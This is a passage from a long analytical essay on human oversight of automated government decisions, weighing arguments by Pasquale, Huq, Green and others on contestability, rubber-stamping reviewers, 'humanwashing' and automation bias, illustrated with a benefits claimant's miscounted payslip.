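The cleaner may care less about who takes the blame than about getting the other $110. To contest the decision, she has to know that software made it. She needs to see the income figure and the payslips behind it to find the duplicate. Her objection has to reach a person or system that can change the payment before her rent is due, and she needs an answer that addresses what she said.

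Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that people lose a meaningful opportunity to contest a decision when they are confused about whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. In what they call "skeuomorphic humanity", a person seems to be in charge but a machine has full control. (A skeuomorph is a design that imitates an older object.) In "faux automation", people secretly do the work of a supposedly automatic system. If the cleaner's letter carries an officer's signature, she may write two pages about her children's needs to a program that only checks numbers. If she thinks there is only a program, she may not write at all, even if a person would have read her letter.

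None of this shows that a person has to hear the challenge. Software could receive the cleaner's objection at midnight, compare the payslips again, find the duplicate and correct the payment before morning. For an arithmetic error, that would be better for her than waiting three weeks for an appointment.

Pasquale argues that in most cases a person must consider the claimant's arguments and answer them. His main example is Nevada's plan to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and drafts a ruling, which a human referee then approves or revises. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which would leave the referee little time to do more than read the draft. An error could also be hard to undo, because a court that reviews the case cannot substitute its own judgment for the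 referee's.

Pasquale thinks that a legal decision should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with the case, and that the official can't delegate the duty to think about it, so checking the draft's facts would not satisfy him. He finds support in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that Aboriginal women held sacred. The law required a minister to consider the representations people had made, and the minister had relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to the representations. Justice Kiefel said a summary would give him only "someone else's view of them".

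It is a good precedent against rubber-stamping but a limited argument against machines. The objection to a summary would still apply if the minister's most trusted adviser had written it. The duty also came from a statute that gave the decision to the minister personally, and a legislature could give a different decision to a computer, as Britain's did for some social security decisions. Pasquale recognises that a minister can't read everything. In one immigration case the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, and he would require the minister to consider only the core arguments and the points that might decide the case.

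He also makes an exception for simple cases with low stakes. If a camera films a driver going through a red light, a computer's description of the event is enough of an explanation. Software can also issue fishing licences, provided that people can appeal to a human being without too much delay or travel. He thinks such cases are relatively rare in government. The cleaner's double payslip is a simple case, but her rent is at stake, so it would probably fall outside the exception.

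Being heard by a human may have value in itself. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* describes the human encounter as essential to feeling heard. Surveys could measure how many people feel this way about machines. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects the general case for such a right.

Whether the cleaner needs a person also depends on what she is contesting. If she says the software counted a payslip twice, a second program could check, preferably one without the same weaknesses. If she says she and her lodger are not a couple, someone or something has to weigh her account, and many people would want a person to do it. If she says it's unfair to count six months of arrears as one month's income, she is asking for an exception or a different rule rather than alleging an error.

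Contestability therefore requires a person to review some challenges after the machine has decided, but not to take part in every decision. As the software improves, fewer claimants will complain about miscounted payslips, and a larger share of complaints will concern rules like the one on arrears. These complaints have to reach someone with authority to make an exception or change the rule.

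## The opposing view: people are owed a good decision, human or machine

The cleaner needs $290 before her rent is due, and she may not mind whether an officer or a program works out the figure. If the program gets it right more often, a rule requiring an officer to do it could leave her worse off. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued more generally in 2020 that nobody has found a sound basis for a general right to a human decision. Where machines are suitable, he would consider giving people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

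Huq writes about governments that use machine learning, software that learns patterns from past cases, to grant benefits to individuals or coerce them. People are involved in every such decision because they design the software and choose the data it learns from. A right to a human decision therefore has to mean, more narrowly, that a person considers the case after the machine has classified the individual. Huq examines four things this might achieve: fewer errors, participation by the person affected, reasoned and individual treatment, and benefits for society at large.

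He himself raises the most awkward case for his view. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when somebody looked into it.

### Whether people make fewer errors

Huq reads American courts as holding that due process requires a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low over many cases, not a correct result in each one. This is why a jury may convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt and sometimes be wrong. On this reading, human and machine decisions should be compared by their error rates, and Huq thinks machines will often have the lower rate on tasks that both can do.

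Part of his evidence comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict that risk from facts the judges also had, such as the current charge and past record. The judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

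A fair comparison is harder than this suggests, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might have jailed a man because of something she saw in the courtroom that never entered the records, and she might have been right.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Both kinds saw similar defendants, because which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and calculated what would have happened if stricter judges had jailed the riskiest of them first. This required no guesses about how anyone in jail would have behaved. The stricter judges actually jailed 13 more defendants in every 100 and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. By following the algorithm's ranking,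 they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing 6.3 more per 100, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing 13 more.

Replacing every judge's choices with the algorithm's would also mean releasing some people the judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate how often those people would have failed to appear, using released defendants with similar records. By this estimate, the algorithm could have cut failures to appear by 24.7% while releasing as many people as the judges did, or jailed 41.8% fewer people with no more failures to appear. It could have done this while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. The results stayed broadly similar even when the researchers assumed that the judges' unrecorded information mattered a great deal.

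They also trained a second model to predict what judges would usually decide about a given defendant. That model did better than the judges it imitated, which suggests that when judges departed from their usual decisions, they were mostly reacting to irrelevant things.

These are simulations, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not proposing that algorithms decide bail. Huq adds that the benefit to society would depend on how others in the justice system responded. The study is strong evidence that judges ranked defendants badly on the one question the law required them to consider, but weaker evidence about decisions that involve several questions at once.

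A simpler case comes from Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a machine-learning tool that predicted which water pipes were defective. According to Huq, the tool was highly effective, but the city gave it up under community pressure and went back to human choices, which found far fewer bad pipes. He covers the case in one sentence and doesn't explain what residents objected to. Still, digging up a pipe shows whether it is defective, so it is hard to see what a resident gains from a person's worse guess. The case does not help much with decisions about people, who have interests in how others treat them.

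Current systems are much more capable than the bail algorithm. In 2024 Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, defended Huq's position in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and said that evidence kept accumulating that machines make fewer errors. He mentioned the version of ChatGPT that passed the American bar exam in March 2023 with a score in the 90th percentile. But neither that result nor the 2026 test of simple questions by Kelly and colleagues compares machines with professionals doing their own jobs.

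### What the claimant gains from a person

People often value having their say even if it changes nothing. Huq doubts that this requires a human listener. An official may be a powerful stranger who hears the claimant's failings, judges her in a few minutes and perhaps takes a dislike to her. Some claimants might find a program less humiliating. He suspects that the demand for human review is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. He also argues that the hope of mercy can't support a right to human review, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

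Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, adds that customers who have used eBay's automated dispute service are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. That may be partly because people who trade a lot have more chances to get into disputes. Losing a dispute over a used camera also matters less than losing a month's rent. His stronger point is that some claimants wait years for a human decision, and many of them might prefer a prompt automated one.

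Catherine Taylor needed more than a sympathetic listener because she had information the machine lacked. Huq replies that a review open to her is also open to people whose claims the machine rightly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. A reviewer can't always tell these people from someone like Catherine.

Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of those 50 claimants appeal, along with 160 people who were ineligible. If the reviewer reverses 30 of the 40 wrong refusals but also 32 of the 160 correct ones, the appeals have corrected 30 errors and created 32.

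Huq thinks this pattern is likely, and that who appeals will depend more on wealth and education than on merit. He cites studies in which officials' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. He also points to the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges no longer had to follow them, differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

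But the two kinds of error may not be equally bad. In the example, the total number of errors goes up by two, but 30 families get money they were owed. If a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as a wrongful payment, the appeals are worth having. Huq answers that errors in a person's favour have victims too, since a wrongly released defendant may attack someone, and money paid to an ineligible claimant could have gone to a person in need. This argument is stronger for bail decisions than for a $110 shortfall.

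Huq also argues that many laws fix in advance which facts count, so a claimant's further reasons could not change the result. This may be an adequate reply to a claimant who wants the office to consider something the rule leaves out, but not to Taylor or the cleaner, who both complain that the machine got a relevant fact wrong. For them Huq recommends better data and regular audits of the whole system, and he holds that a single mistake doesn't by itself show that the state has wronged anyone. Taylor can't wait for the next audit because she needs somewhere to live, but Huq's argument would still allow an agency to let her correct her record and have the software decide again.

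### Reasons and individual treatment

The state may owe people reasons for what it does to them, whatever the outcome, but Huq observes that governments often give none. Police stop people in the street without stating a justification, and the Supreme Court declines most cases without explaining why. He adds that a machine's decision does have reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose the machine's aims and data.

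He is also unconvinced that machines are harder to understand than people. We can't look inside a judge's head, and she may not know how she reached her conclusion. With software, an engineer can change one input at a time and see whether the output changes. This is an advantage, but the point about designers is weaker. The designers' reasons may explain why the office uses the software, but not why it counted the cleaner's payslip twice. Officials often fail to give reasons, but that doesn't show that they needn't give them.

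To the objection that machines don't treat people as individuals, Huq gives the familiar reply that people generalise too. He then considers a more careful version of the objection, borrowed from recent philosophy. Suppose the screensaver on his laptop is blue nine-tenths of the time. While he is out, he believes the screen is blue because it usually is. His friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both have good grounds for the belief, but if the screen had been red, she would have noticed and he would have gone on believing it was blue.

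A court that found a man guilty because most people like him are guilty would be in the position of the absent owner, since it would convict him even if he had done nothing. This would also fail to deter crime, because obeying the law would not protect anyone from punishment. Huq accepts that this may count against using statistics to assign blame for past acts, but he replies that governments mostly use machine learning for predictions, and that deterrence is the state's interest and not the defendant's. The first reply fairly limits the objection. The second is less convincing, because a man whom the court would have convicted whether or not he was guilty surely has a complaint of his own.

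### Effects on everyone else

A human decision may benefit people other than the person it concerns. Human review slows a government down, which could be welcome if the alternative is a rapid increase in drone killings. It might stop officials from trusting computers too readily. It might also limit the power of the large organisations that own the data, or let the law develop as judges hear new cases.

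Huq allows that some of these concerns could justify a human role in particular places, including the drone example. But he thinks an individual right is a poor way to address them, because it works only when scattered individuals choose to use it against much stronger organisations. He compares it to online privacy rules based on consent, under which people give up their data for small rewards. He would rather audit the systems or break up the concentrations of power directly.

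### What a well-calibrated decision would be

By Huq's basic definition, a tool is well calibrated if it doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards of performance. This is looser than the statistical meaning of calibration, which is that the probabilities a system gives match how often the predicted events happen. Huq wants courts to be able to enforce the right, and wants it to cover due process, privacy and equality as well.

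Suppose the benefits software estimates the probability that each claim form contains an error. If its estimates are calibrated, about 20 of every 200 forms it scores at 10% will contain an error. If 60 do, those scores are too low.

Calibration is necessary for trusting such scores, but it isn't enough. If 8% of all forms contain errors, software that gives every form a score of 8% is perfectly calibrated but can't help the office choose which forms to check.

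Calibrated scores can also treat groups unequally. Suppose the software scores every form either 10% or 50%, and both scores are accurate for claimants with one job and for those with several. The office immediately pays claimants whose forms score 10% and holds the other forms for inspection.

| | One job | Several jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Forms received | 100 | 100 |
| Forms scored at 50% and held | 20 | 60 |
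| Held forms that have no error | 10 | 30 |
| All forms that have no error | 82 | 66 |
| Share of error-free forms held | 12% | 45% |

Half of the held forms in each group are error-free, so by that measure the software treats the groups alike. Yet a claimant with several jobs who fills in the form correctly is almost four times as likely to wait for her money. Huq cites research on bail tools showing that equalising one such measure makes another unequal. He argues that going back to human decisions wouldn't remove the conflict and would probably add errors. Even if the software becomes better calibrated, someone still has to choose which inequality matters more.

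That choice falls within the limits Huq himself places on machines. He would rule them out for decisions with an ethical element, and where there is too little past data or nothing suitable to predict. If no measure captures how much a teacher contributes to her pupils' progress, for example, a school should not have software evaluate her. Critics raise the same problem about tools that are supposed to measure a defendant's propensity for violence. When Huq wrote, machine learning also did badly at questions of cause and effect. In one study of hip replacements, the software could predict which patients would live long enough to benefit, but not how much the operation would help each patient.

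Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, describes some of what the right would require in practice: thoughtful design, adequate testing before use, and repeated audits afterwards. He argues that bias in software can in principle be corrected mathematically, while bias in people is very hard to remove. He thinks people may one day claim a right to a machine decision where machines do better.

### When the power to override does harm

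In 1979 Moor had already tested three rules that might protect people from computer decisions, and rejected all of them.

One possible rule is that computers should never make a decision that people want to make themselves. Moor agreed that a computer shouldn't tell anyone which shoe to put on first, because that would take away a small freedom for no benefit. But he argued that if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives than a doctor's, people's wish to decide for themselves would not be a good enough reason to let patients die.

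Another rule would reserve for people whatever they do more competently than computers. Moor made an exception for jobs such as factory work and long space voyages, which can be so dull or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than to make a person do them. Accuracy was therefore not his only concern.

Under the most attractive of the three rules, computers should never make decisions that people can't override. Moor imagines that computers drive cars and that deaths and injuries fall substantially as a result, but that the accident rate soars when people override the computer. In that case, he sees a persuasive moral argument for removing the override.

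He built the example to give this result, so it isn't evidence of how often real overrides do harm. It does show that the power to override isn't a safeguard in itself. Anyone who defends that power has to count the accidents it causes as well as those it prevents.

The example is about a person taking over from the computer during a journey. It doesn't follow that nobody should be able to take the cars off the road if a software update makes them dangerous. Moor gave people a duty to keep questioning a computer's use, and that duty would be pointless if they couldn't act on the answers.

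### Whether human flaws justify machine decisions

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, give the name "Awful Human Argument" to the reasoning that machines should take over decisions because people decide badly. They agree that people are often biased, inconsistent and slow. But they think machines make a different kind of decision, so comparing the two means comparing "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones".

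One difference is that algorithms, as Solove and Matsumi argue, favour facts that are easy to express as numbers. A college that wanted perfectly consistent admissions could rank applicants by grades and test scores, but it would miss the applicant with an unusual life or a rare skill. It may also want a varied class, which means deliberately treating some applicants differently, and Solove and Matsumi say machines struggle with this. Their claim is weaker now that a language model can read an applicant's essay and weigh it against the rest of the class, though the college would still have to decide how much variety is worth.

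They also question what "accurate" means. Whether a defendant committed the crime is a matter of fact, but no fact makes four years the correct sentence. An algorithm may predict whether he will reoffend, but it can't determine how much that should count towards his punishment. The sentence also affects the risk being predicted, because prison may make him more likely to reoffend or, with education and training, less likely. Kleinberg and colleagues faced a related problem when they had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

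Software can also repeat a bias in far more cases than any official could. Solove and Matsumi think human inconsistency has some value, since a claimant whom one officer treats unfairly may do better with the next. Coglianese replies that a consistent bias is easier to correct. Both can be right, since one change to the code could end it for every claimant at once, but the number treated unfairly before then depends on how soon somebody looks for the bias.

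Solove and Matsumi quote Huq's statement that machines are not yet suited to decisions with ethical components. Both sides accept this exception but disagree about how many decisions it covers. Huq thinks machines could plausibly handle welfare, hiring, bail and the predictive part of sentencing. Solove and Matsumi see value judgments throughout decisions like these, and fear that a precise forecast will draw attention away from those judgments.

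Bail in New York is a good test, because the law reduced the judge's task to a single prediction. Someone still had to decide how high the risk must be before a person who has not been convicted goes to jail. Kleinberg and colleagues leave that choice to society. A legislature could set the threshold openly and let software apply it, which would suit Huq. Solove and Matsumi would worry that officials would stop asking whether the threshold was right.

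They don't conclude that a human decision is always better, and they doubt that adding a person to a machine will usually fix its faults. They even agree that the law should aim at good decisions. The two sides therefore have little to argue about in the case of the cleaner's duplicated payslip, since there is a correct figure and she should get whichever method finds it more reliably. The two sides would find it harder to agree about a claimant who shares a flat with a former partner, because the office must first decide what counts as living together as a couple.

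## The criticism that oversight rules give false assurance

Huq and his critics Solove and Matsumi disagree about machines, but neither side expects much from a person who checks a machine's output. If they are right, a law that allows automated systems as long as somebody reviews them may allow systems that nobody effectively checks. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this has happened, and that legislators assumed people can oversee algorithms without looking into whether they can.

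### What the 41 policies ask for

Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and read academic and news coverage of AI regulation. He also collected documents on two controversial American uses of risk scores, one in criminal justice and one in child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He found 41 documents that require or recommend some human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by their main requirement or recommendation.

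| Main demand | Laws and bills | Official guidance | Risk-score documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on solely automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| "Meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The first group includes Article 22 of the GDPR and similar laws in countries such as Kenya and South Africa. Twelve of these laws let people request human review after a decision. In the second group, Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact, and the company behind COMPAS encourages staff to override its scores when their professional judgment differs. The seven documents in the third group warn against token review. None defines "meaningful" review precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh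 all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

The totals do not reliably measure how common each approach is worldwide, because Green did not draw a random sample and 10 of the 14 documents on discretion come from the two American cases.

### Green's two charges

Green first argues that people can't do what these policies require. He relies mainly on experiments and field studies in which people accepted bad advice from algorithms and rejected good advice. He also makes a more general argument, drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green thinks judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

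This criticism is more convincing for forecasts than for calculations. A judge who reads that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court can't check the figure against anything. But a benefits officer can see that a payslip appears twice on her screen, even if the software is usually better at arithmetic than she is.

The second charge is that if review doesn't remove an algorithm's faults, a policy that requires review makes a faulty algorithm look safe to use. Green's main example is the Loomis case of 2016, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court's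 worries about errors and due process remain. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough, and whether it belonged in sentencing at all.

Green also thinks these policies move the blame from the people who chose the algorithm to those who operate it, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies that supplied the technology also blamed the operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible.

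Better reviewers would answer only part of his criticism. If it is unjust for the police to track residents by their faces, a reviewer who removes every false match only makes the tracking more accurate and harder to oppose. Experiments on reviewers could not settle whether the tracking is unjust.

### Adding a reviewer to escape the rules

A law that restricts only fully automated decisions gives an organisation a reason to add a person who changes nothing. An officer who spent five minutes checking each of the benefits office's 40 daily claims would need more than three hours. If she clicks "approve" after ten seconds on each, she finishes in under seven minutes, and the office can say that a person decided every claim.

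In Britain this could leave the cleaner worse off than if the office had no reviewer, because the safeguards in the 2025 Act apply only to solely automated decisions. If software alone cut her payment, she could demand that a person look at it. If an officer clicked "approve", the office could reply that a person already had. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that Parliament has now also limited the right to meaningful information about a system's logic to solely automated decisions, and that critics think the new law encourages token human involvement.

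Human oversight that exists only on paper shouldn't exempt an organisation from the EU's rules on automated decisions. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes 2018 EU guidelines that say an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice also found that Article 22 could apply even though the bank formally made the decision. But a regulator or claimant first has to discover that the person overseeing the system approves its decisions without reviewing them.

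The AI Act also gives providers a way to avoid the oversight duty. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) highlights Article 6(3), which lets a provider judge for itself that a system in a listed area, such as public benefits, poses no significant risk. The system then falls outside the high-risk class and no longer has to be designed for human oversight. One permitted ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". No authority has to approve this judgment before the system goes on sale, and the article doesn't specify what the reviewer must be able to do. Staff may also rely too heavily on a system that is only supposed to support them. The European Commission has tried to narrow the exemption. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines say adding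 a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

Wilson and colleagues call the general practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies advertise their environmental virtues and keep quiet about the damage they do. Their point is wider than Green's because humanwashing can happen even when there is no rule to evade. A supplier can write "human in the loop" in a brochure because it reassures buyers. They also describe another legal incentive, which came from the AI Liability Directive that the EU proposed and then withdrew in 2025. The directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so suppliers had a reason to mention a human without explaining what that person did.

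Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they think the phrase is likely to be humanwashing. These are good questions to ask a supplier, but a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has measured the effect, and a manager can sincerely believe that the officers check every file.

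### Why regulators can't easily tell

An inspector visiting the benefits office can see the officer's training certificate and the override button, but not whether the officer would notice a wrong payment and press the button. Bauer describes this as a mismatch, since the law requires an ability but nearly all the evidence is about procedure. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a person really made a decision.

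A single mistake does little to prove that the officer trusted the software too much. She may have approved the cleaner's $180 after reading the payslips herself and miscounting. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, including when the officer approved each claim. Two hundred approvals ten seconds apart would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping, but approvals five minutes apart would be weaker evidence of real review, since she might have been on the phone.

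Override rates can mislead as well. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 payments, 20 of which the software got wrong, and each officer overrides 20. The first corrects 18 of the wrong payments and wrongly changes two correct ones, which leaves four errors. The second corrects one and wrongly changes 19, which leaves 38 errors, nearly twice as many as there would have been without her review. An inspector who looked only at the override rate would rate them equally. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends that inspectors also look at the reasons for corrections, the time spent and the reviewers' training, and read individual cases. It warns that complaints can mislead too, because people may not complain if they don't know how to or fear it will count against them.

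Payments at least have a correct amount. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which they think the answer is less clear. A provider says its system is fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men for interview, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. The overseer accepts the list. She has missed the provider's target by one candidate, but EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio, so an inspector can't simply mark her decision as an error.

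Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has heard of automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a useless reviewer could pass. Or researchers can run an experiment, counting the errors that reviewers catch while monitoring the system for a set time. This measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it needs specialists, and the office might have to repeat it whenever the software or the staff changed. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the answers leave doubt. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it did its best.

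Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, wants the supplier to back its claim with money. Suppose an error costs the office $1,000, and the office can prove only half of the errors. To cover the office's losses, the supplier would have to promise at least $2,000 for each proven error (in general, the loss divided by the share of errors that can be proved). A supplier with sham reviewers would pay out more often, so it should be less willing to make the promise. But a court may refuse to enforce a payment larger than the actual loss, and the money would go to the office, not the cleaner.

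### Institutional oversight

Green proposes examining the system before anyone uses it. Under what he calls institutional oversight, an agency must justify the algorithm in writing, and then the public or an elected body must review and approve the justification.

The written justification first addresses whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green mentions face recognition by the police. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

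| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

At the benefits office, adding up payslips needs little discretion, so good software could do nearly all of it. Deciding whether two adults live as a couple needs much more discretion, so an officer should decide. The software may assist her only if tests show that it improves her decisions.

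The office would also have to show that the software is trustworthy for the office's own claims. Green's conditions include accuracy, fairness, and access to the source code, training data and development process. A commercial language model could fail the access condition no matter how well it calculated payments, because companies rarely publish their training data. That condition seems too strict for a task where the office can check the answers directly.

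If the office wants its officers to oversee the software, it needs evidence that they can. Green suggests testing the arrangement with members of the public first, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the officers themselves. Suppose the office takes 500 old claims whose correct payments it knows. The software gets 50 wrong. Officers who review its proposals correct 15 of those errors but introduce five new ones, leaving 40. Officers who work without the software get 30 wrong. Green would not let the office adopt this arrangement, because the officers make worse decisions with the software than without it. The office could redesign the screen and test again, buy better software, or continue without software.

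If the results are good, the office publishes them along with a plan for monitoring the officers' overrides once the system is running. Green's model for the second stage is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval, after a public meeting, before using it. National agencies could invite written comments, as American agencies already do for new regulations. At a public meeting, a welfare adviser might point out that the software treats six months of arrears as one month's income. The office could then fix the rule before anyone lost her rent money. If the system failed later, the manager and the council could not easily blame an officer for a decision they had defended in public.

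Language models change so often that the office would need to repeat its tests after each update. Public approval also doesn't guarantee protection for claimants, who are a minority of voters. A council that wants to save money might approve software that treats them badly.

### What defenders of oversight reply

One reply is that a weak check is better than none. That is true if the office would have used the software anyway, because review in the imaginary test cut the software's errors from 50 to 40. But officers working alone made only 30 errors. If the council approved the software only because somebody promised that officers would check it, the rule has left claimants with ten more errors than before. Green's second charge therefore depends on what an agency would have done without the rule, which his survey of policy documents can't establish.

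Defenders can also say that the rules have improved. Since Green's study, Colorado and California have both acted, and they now look for evidence of independent review. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which calls sham review "fictional human oversight", recommends that organisations test whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer. Fox Rothschild (2025), a law firm summarising EDPS guidance, likewise lists the authority to act "without fear of repercussions", which would have helped the Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

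Green anticipated some of this, since seven of the 41 documents he studied already called for meaningful review. He replies that American judges have full authority to depart from risk scores, and still tend to do so in harmful ways. Stricter rules can stop officers from clicking through decisions without reviewing them, but they help less when an honest officer can't tell which payments are wrong.

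Agencies' own goals can also weaken a good oversight rule. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola warns that agencies often adopt AI to save time, and that productivity targets then discourage staff from questioning it. An officer who stops to phone an employer, for example, falls behind her colleagues. Spatola would test whether reviewers can still spot failures after they have grown used to the system, because a test in their first week would miss any decline.

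The most direct recent answer to Green is *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which cites his warning about an illusion of control and tries to set out how oversight could work. Its main idea is to divide oversight among several people. In the benefits office, an officer would correct individual claims as they came in, an analyst would study results over weeks and have recurring faults repaired, and a compliance officer would use complaints to enforce legal duties. The researchers also wrote a template for recording who does what and tried it on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, the template revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

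This brings the two sides closer, because the analyst and the compliance officer oversee the system as a whole, the level at which Green wants more attention. But although the trials showed that the template can reveal gaps in a plan, they did not measure whether fewer errors got through. *Keeping an Eye on AI* concedes that oversight can become symbolic and that compliance is hard to test. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an earlier attempt to define the conditions for good oversight, also describes the evidence as mixed.

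The hardest objection for institutional oversight to answer is that it can miss unusual cases. A council might approve software for adding up income, a task that seems to need little discretion, without considering a claimant whose building burned down last week. The approval settles how the office will treat claims in general, but she needs someone to look at hers before the decision letter goes out, or at least soon afterwards. Green does not propose abolishing human review of individual cases. He wants agencies to stop citing it as the reason a doubtful system is safe, and to show that it works wherever they rely on it.

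## Can human reviewers catch a machine's errors?

In experiments, people checking a machine's output have caught some of its errors but missed many, often more than half. They tend to do better when they know the task well and can check the output against something else. Organisations already depend heavily on human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and others studied 86 multi-step AI agent systems in use and found that 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate them.

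### Why people miss a machine's errors

An officer may approve the cleaner's $180 without opening her payslips because of limited attention rather than laziness, since people whose software is usually right will attend to other things. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automated systems in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. The review attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention, and found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to deal with.

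Eye-tracking supports this explanation. In an experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists looked less often and for less time at cases in which the AI had missed a cancer. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%.

Opening the file doesn't fully protect the officer from anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a figure they have already seen. A judge who would have put a defendant's risk of missing court at 15% might settle on 25% after seeing a score of 30%. Even in simple arithmetic, an officer who adds up four payslips and gets a lower total than the software may assume she made the mistake.

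Reviewers also become less vigilant when errors are rare. If the software gets two claims in 100 wrong, an officer who checks 40 a day will see no errors on some days. Lisanne Bainbridge, whose *Ironies of Automation* Green draws on, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The frequency of errors may also affect how much evidence a reviewer wants before objecting. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this possibility for software that sorts scans by risk, because some radiologists then read lists with far more cancers than usual.

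Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. The study was observational, so something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, may have contributed.

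Bainbridge had described the general problem in 1983, when the machines ran factories and flew aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify, and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. Operators have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is the hardest part of the job, but they have had little practice because the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because a more reliable machine can leave its operator less able to replace it. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

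Bainbridge also doubted that operators could check a computer that works faster and uses more information than they can. At best, they could judge whether its decisions looked acceptable. A benefits officer who stopped calculating payments two years ago may be limited to the same judgment, even if she could once have spotted a duplicated payslip at a glance.

### Catching wrong decisions and overturning right ones

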